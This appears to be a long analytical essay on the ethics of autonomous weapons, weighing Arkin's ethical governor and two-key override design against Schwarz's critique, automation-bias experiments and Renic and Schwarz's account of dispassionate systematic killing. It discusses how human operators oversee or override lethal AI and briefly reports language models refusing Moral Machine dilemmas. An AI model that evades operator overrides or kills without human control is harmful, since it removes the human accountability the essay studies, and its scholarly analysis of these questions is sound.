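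In each case, the moral conclusion depends mostly on what the authors chose to minimise. The fault lies in that choice rather than in the if/then form, which Schwarz often blames. Her own view also fits that form: if a decision is about killing someone, then a human being must make it. Riesen's principle is not an algorithm like Arkin's, because nobody could apply it without first judging what justice requires. Riesen accepts in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) that autonomous weapons "inherit their goals from us". Schwarz agrees, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to reject the weapons.

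Analytic philosophers also vary more than her account implies. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons but reject the usual consequentialist case for them. They rely on what they call the "non-aggregative structure of right" in just war theory, which means that a large enough benefit to some people does not simply cancel the rights of others. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, begins with a moral presumption against harming anyone.

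Abstract argument can also challenge the limit itself. In *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, Trumbull (2023) argues that double effect cannot justify attacks that will foreseeably harm innocent civilians, because people lose their right to life only by doing something morally relevant. This view is close to the restrictive theory Schwarz asked for in 2018. Comparing numbers can also support a case against a war. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, a reply to McMahan, Lucas (2025) says that McMahan's case against the campaign rests on a "comparative moral calculus" of Palestinian civilians harmed and Israeli lives saved.

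### What to do about the taxi

A commander facing the convoy has to weigh lives under any ethical theory, since nobody can tell whether harm is excessive without comparing it with something. Schwarz accepts that people weigh, but denies that weighing is optimising. In "Engineering Moral Failure?" she takes the distinction from Thomas Beschorner and Florian Krause. When people weigh, they imagine how an uncertain future might go, they can reach a decision that no fixed sequence of steps would have produced, and they expect others to judge them for it.

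She builds her alternative on these features. In the 2025 essay, she describes ethics as an open-ended, deliberative and relational practice that rests on trust and on people's awareness that they can hurt one another. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, she adds that someone with a narrow role in a bureaucracy is still responsible for questioning its rules. She argues that those who decide to kill must "tolerate the discomfort of an irresolvable ethical challenge". She also wants military personnel to practise ethical reasoning in advance, so that they recognise moral problems when they arise.

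In the taxi case, Schwarz's approach offers questions more than an answer. The commander might ask who is in the taxi, whether the attack can wait, what destroying this convoy would achieve and how the survivors will live with the result. Asking some of these questions could save the passengers, and the prototype takes none of them into account. But if the taxi stays where it is and the convoy is about to reach a town, the commander still has to choose whether to attack. Two conscientious officers could follow Schwarz's advice and choose differently, and she offers no way to say which was wrong, apart from a strong leaning towards restraint. She would probably accept this, since she thinks that in ethics there are often only better and worse decisions.

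Abstract principles could inform ethical deliberation without replacing it. In the doctoral thesis *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, Underwood (2019), a lieutenant colonel, argues that soldiers' own deliberation about whom to kill should include reasons drawn from the ethics of individual self-defence.

There is also a case for writing numbers down, because anyone can read Arkin's table and ask why a target rated 2 should justify any civilian harm, while an officer's private sense of proportion is much harder to challenge. In her 2025 essay, Schwarz warns that once ethics consists of variables, whoever has power can adjust them to suit their aims. That is true, but the powerful can also pressure an officer, and a changed number at least leaves a record. That record is useful only if someone outside the chain of command can see it, and armies have reasons to keep such tables secret.

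### Systems that learn from data

Arkin's governor applies rules that people wrote, whereas many current systems learn from examples. Schwarz means her argument to cover both. Her 2025 chapter opens with a 1954 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener thought a machine unable to learn would be "completely literal minded", so people had to examine its principles before letting it decide anything. He thought a machine that could learn would not necessarily decide as they would have.

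Training is itself a form of optimisation. In a simple version, developers adjust a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise its average error over $N$ examples:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer to example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the answer the developers want, and $\ell$ measures the error. The developers choose the examples, the target answers and the error measure, so Schwarz's objection to a goal fixed in advance also applies to training. This choice is unusually visible in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), where researchers trained agents on different moral preferences and then compared the agents' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas with human judgments.

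Her objection about what calculation leaves out applies less well to language models. A language model can take grief into account without anyone defining a variable for it, because it has learned from an enormous amount of writing about grief. Given a description of the taxi, a current model can suggest waiting, mention the passengers' families or argue that the damage limit is too high. Schwarz holds that AI can at best mimic the human basis of moral judgment. Even if she is right, a weapon that raised these points would omit less than the governor does, provided its training also let them affect whether it fired.

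Some research on language models measures their agreement with people's preferences, which Schwarz warned against confusing with ethics. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models agree more closely with the Moral Machine's players, and that the improvement follows a power law. The researchers value the data for recording a range of preferences instead of a single correct answer. But the players favoured people of high status, so a model that ignored status would count as less aligned on that factor. The 2025 fine-tuning study found that models at first often refused the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms, an option the original game did not give its human players.

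Learned systems also weaken the case for explicit numbers. A network trained on past strikes would trade convoys against taxis at some rate that nobody had written down. Investigators would have to infer it from many test cases, varying several features at once and estimating the effect of each, as the Moral Machine's researchers did. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) already applies the Moral Machine's nine comparisons to language models under different personas. The method is a poor way to decide which trade-offs a weapon should make, but it could help outsiders work out the rates a weapon already uses.

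## Human judgment, responsibility and the claim that machines would kill more humanely

Arkin wanted people to make the final decision, so the interface he and Ulam designed in 2012 lets two operators with keys override the software when it blocks an attack. If the weapon then breaks the rules, it does so because the operators chose to allow it. Schwarz doubts that people in this position have enough control to bear the responsibility.

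### Who can overrule the governor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, had already worked out the logic of an override. Let $G$ be true when the governor permits fire, and $O$ true when the operator overrides it. The weapon may fire when

$$F = G \oplus O$$

is true. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so exactly one of the two must be true. An override therefore turns a refusal into permission and permission into a refusal.

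One operator can stop a shot immediately from the console. Permitting a forbidden shot takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The screen lists every constraint the shot would violate, with an explanation, and the operator has to check them off one by one. The system then notifies higher authorities. The designers also wanted a record to go to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities.

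Taken literally, the formula has a flaw. Suppose an operator overrides a permission to fire, and the governor then re-evaluates the situation and withdraws the permission itself. If the override is still active, it would reverse that decision and permit firing. A working version would have to cancel the override, or require the second key, whenever the governor's decision changed.

Arkin and his co-authors were uneasy about letting people permit forbidden shots. Their justification for allowing it came from Walzer, who lets leaders override the laws of war only when facing an "imminent catastrophe". But they generally advised against permitting such shots and thought it might be wiser to leave the option out, so that the system could err only by not firing.

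Operators also accept responsibility before the mission. The responsibility advisor checks their identity and training, then shows them each obligation to fire, with related cases from the news, and any prohibition that has changed since they trained. They click through these and type their names. This procedure was a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Arkin and colleagues thought explicit acceptance made the problem solvable, but called it naive to expect the advisor to solve it completely.

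In the published test, an experimenter played a naive user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not measure whether users understood them or acted differently as a result, and a user's click is weak evidence of either.

### Schwarz on the person at the screen

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz follows the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in arguing that, to act as a moral agent, an operator must know enough to foresee likely outcomes and must reach the decision by their own process, free from undue influence. She argues that weapons using AI make both conditions hard to meet.

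Schwarz begins by arguing that people under time pressure tend to reason automatically instead of slowly and deliberately, ignoring missing evidence and suppressing doubt. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer more than its reliability warrants. Once a computer has proposed an answer, they often stop looking for evidence against it. Military programmes add to the time pressure because they are often designed for speed. The US Army's ATLAS project, for example, aims to let vehicle crews find and engage targets three times faster than they can manually.

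The operator also depends on the system's description of the scene. In the cemetery run, the governor's explanation would include a cultural landmark but not a funeral. With a neural network, even the developers may not know why it chose a target. Schwarz illustrates this with a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The example supports her point less than it seems to, because the researchers deliberately chose training photographs that would produce this mistake. They wanted to see whether people would notice it, and far fewer trusted the network after seeing which parts of each picture it had used. Better displays can therefore reduce the operator's ignorance, if there is time to study them.

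If the strike goes wrong, the operator may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but protects the technology and the institution behind it rather than people. An operator who typed her name before the mission, and then had a few seconds to question an identification that the system rated as high-confidence, would fit this description well.

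Arkin's two-key rule does not address this problem. If an operator defers to a mistaken refusal, the weapon does not fire, which is usually the safer mistake. Deferring to a mistaken permission is more dangerous, because the emergency stop helps only if the operator sees a reason to press it. The interface therefore protects better against operators who want to break the rules than against those who trust the machine too much.

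Schwarz traces this deference partly to what Günther Anders called "Promethean shame", the feeling of inferiority that people have towards their own products. Someone who feels slow and unreliable beside a computer has a reason to let it decide. The longer people do so, the less they practise moral judgment and the worse they become at it, a process called moral de-skilling. This danger is plausible, since most skills fade without use, but Schwarz does not measure it. Testing this would require following officers through years of work with such systems and comparing their moral reasoning with that of officers who worked without them.

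### What the experiments found

The evidence on automation bias is better. Schwarz relies on a 2004 conference paper by the engineer Missy Cummings about decision aids for urgent tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI, whose competence the researchers described as higher or lower. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

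Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. The researchers had considered that officers might be more prone to it, because war rewards speed and because officers know their own limits.

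The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the design cannot prove it, because the cadets took part in May 2025 and the public survey dates from before July 2023, when far fewer people had used AI. Just under 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Still, the results count against Schwarz's claim that outcomes are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions", since the skew depends on who is deciding and what they know.

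Kahn and colleagues also cite evidence that is more favourable to her. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the governor could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

Military accidents show why a general instruction to trust or distrust the machine would not help. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

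Even a well-trained officer needs time to check a recommendation. Twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the larger cell's work was surely routine, but twenty people cannot give each target the scrutiny that 2,000 could.

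### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin questions how good human judgment is, arguing that robots will never be perfectly ethical in battle but could behave better than soldiers. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether someone is armed may shoot to stay alive. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait and move closer, even at the risk of being destroyed.

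He adds that engineers can build robots without the anger and fear that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Robots can also avoid the human tendency to force new information to fit existing beliefs, which he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster. In time they may detect more than soldiers do, for instance with radar that penetrates walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than any person could.

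For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies on a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office, based on a survey of soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq. Some of the answers he reproduces were:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
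| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated non-combatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or obtain important information. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, and this figure best supports Arkin's point about emotion.

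These numbers make it hard to treat a human decision as a safeguard in itself. They also complicate the worry about de-skilling, since more than a quarter of these troops had already faced moral situations that their training had not prepared them for. But most of the figures measure attitudes, and the question about mistreatment did not cover shootings. They include no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a robot's, and Arkin had no results from robots.

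Emotion can also restrain soldiers. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of some 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have disputed Marshall's research. If he was even roughly right, though, many soldiers were reluctant to kill, and a robot that feels no rage would not feel that reluctance either. Schwarz similarly says that people can show mercy or pity even to an enemy.

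In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers only in limited situations, as assistants to human troops, and "not soon and not easily". He has in mind wars between states, not counterinsurgency, where fighters mix with civilians. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards but opposes a ban before research has shown what the technology can do. He thinks there might be a moral duty to use robots if they did prove better at obeying the law. In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, he estimated that battlefield use of ethical autonomy was "a decade or two away".

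Doing better per attack might not be enough. If $N$ is the number of attacks and $r$ the average civilian harm in each, total harm is

$$H = N \times r.$$

A weapon that halved $r$ would still increase total harm by half if its owners attacked three times as often. Arkin acknowledges the objection that robots may make it easier to start wars and says he has answered it elsewhere. But a comparison of robots with soldiers in the same engagement measures only $r$.

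### Killing without anger

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear have caused many atrocities, but they argue that Arkin's comparison leaves out the people who killed calmly, as part of a system. They are concerned about "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and calculating how best to eliminate them take priority over everything else.

They give examples from several periods. In the Second Boer War, the British organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and counted the weekly "bag". The Nazis sorted camp prisoners with coloured triangles. American commanders in Vietnam measured success by the body count, which encouraged troops to treat anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a potential enemy. An intelligence source said that people in the US drone programme stopped using a target's name and the target became "just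 a 'selector' to an analyst".

Renic and Schwarz explain these cases with three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described. Authorisation lets people pass the moral decision to a higher authority, routinisation occupies them with a series of small tasks, and dehumanisation places the victims outside ordinary moral rules. They argue that with an autonomous weapon, the computer's apparent superiority gives it that authority. Designers, commanders and operators each perform one part of the killing, and the software reduces the targeted person to a pattern in data.

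This history refutes the idea that removing emotion removes the danger. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes unemotional ones, such as helping the war effort and eliminating people who might fight later. He replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but the software would not need to think this way. Officials who did could write the policy into the target list, and a robot would carry it out without emotion. The governor's prohibitions would help only if those officials left them in place.

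The cases are weaker evidence about machines, because people designed and ran all these systems. Renic and Schwarz also chose examples that ended badly, so the history cannot show how often systematic methods lead to atrocity. They state that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide, and they accept that the laws of war are a system that limits violence. Listing hospitals that pilots may not bomb also involves classifying and standardising, and it saves lives.

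However, replacing soldiers with machines removes people who might refuse to kill. At My Lai in 1968, American troops murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and an American helicopter crew landed to protect some of the survivors. Arkin could cite the murders as evidence that soldiers are less humane than machines would be, while Schwarz could cite the crew as evidence of the value of human judgment. A robot with sound rules might not have taken part, but if its rules had classified the villagers as enemies, nothing in them would have stopped it.

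The claim that such systems also numb the people who work in them has mixed support. Renic and Schwarz open with Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot who felt immense guilt over his minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders wrote to him that modern people could be used "like screws in a machine" in acts whose effects they could not imagine. Eatherly's guilt shows that he was not numb, but it came too late to prevent any deaths. Renic and Schwarz note that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy with their targets and psychological strain.

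Renic and Schwarz also argue that killing someone with an autonomous weapon violates that person's dignity, even if a piloted drone would have fired the same missile, because nothing in the process can recognise the target as a person. Artillery crews often cannot see whom they are killing either, so the argument seems to count against some weapons that most armies accept. Renic and Schwarz answer that people often fail to recognise their victims' humanity, whereas machines lack the capacity to do so. That difference matters most where someone has the time and information to use the capacity, as a drone crew does when watching a man walk with his son. It matters less for a gunner firing at map coordinates.

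### Defences of the weapons and evidence from war

Defenders reply that humans remain involved. Deane Baker argues that autonomous weapons reflect the intentions of those who deploy them and can therefore comply with the ethics and laws of war. Kevin Jon Heller says that these weapons do not "decide" anything and only execute targeting rules that people have programmed. Renic and Schwarz call such observations true but incomplete, because developers train AI systems as well as program them. Heller's description fits Arkin's governor better than a trained classifier, since nobody wrote rules for how the classifier tells a fighter from a farmer.

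The record of human error gives Arkin some support. Renic and Schwarz cite a study by Larry Lewis, who found that close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from human misidentification. A machine that identified targets more accurately might have prevented many of them. But a machine that warned a human crew when an identification was uncertain might have done the same while keeping someone in place who could show mercy, so the finding supports improving identification more than it supports removing people.

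Current wars have not yet provided a clear test of whether machines would kill more humanely. Kahn and colleagues describe Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, Ukraine's use of Delta and similar systems to combine battlefield data, and the US military's use of Maven to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. These systems all inform human decisions, so civilian deaths in those wars cannot show how a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself compares with a soldier. Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports of operators having only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. If so, the important moral decision was how much doubt to accept, and it was made before any operator reviewed a target.

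Arkin is now working on a way to score such weapons before deployment. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he, Wagner and colleagues propose "readiness levels", in a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that baseline. Letters mark abilities beyond the law, such as A for following Walzer's principle of double intention. Testers would run many simulated variants of each mission, again with the convoy and the taxi as the example, which would provide far more evidence than the two original runs did. But the scores compare a weapon with a legal minimum, while Arkin's claim compares weapons with soldiers, so testing it would require human crews to face the same convoys.
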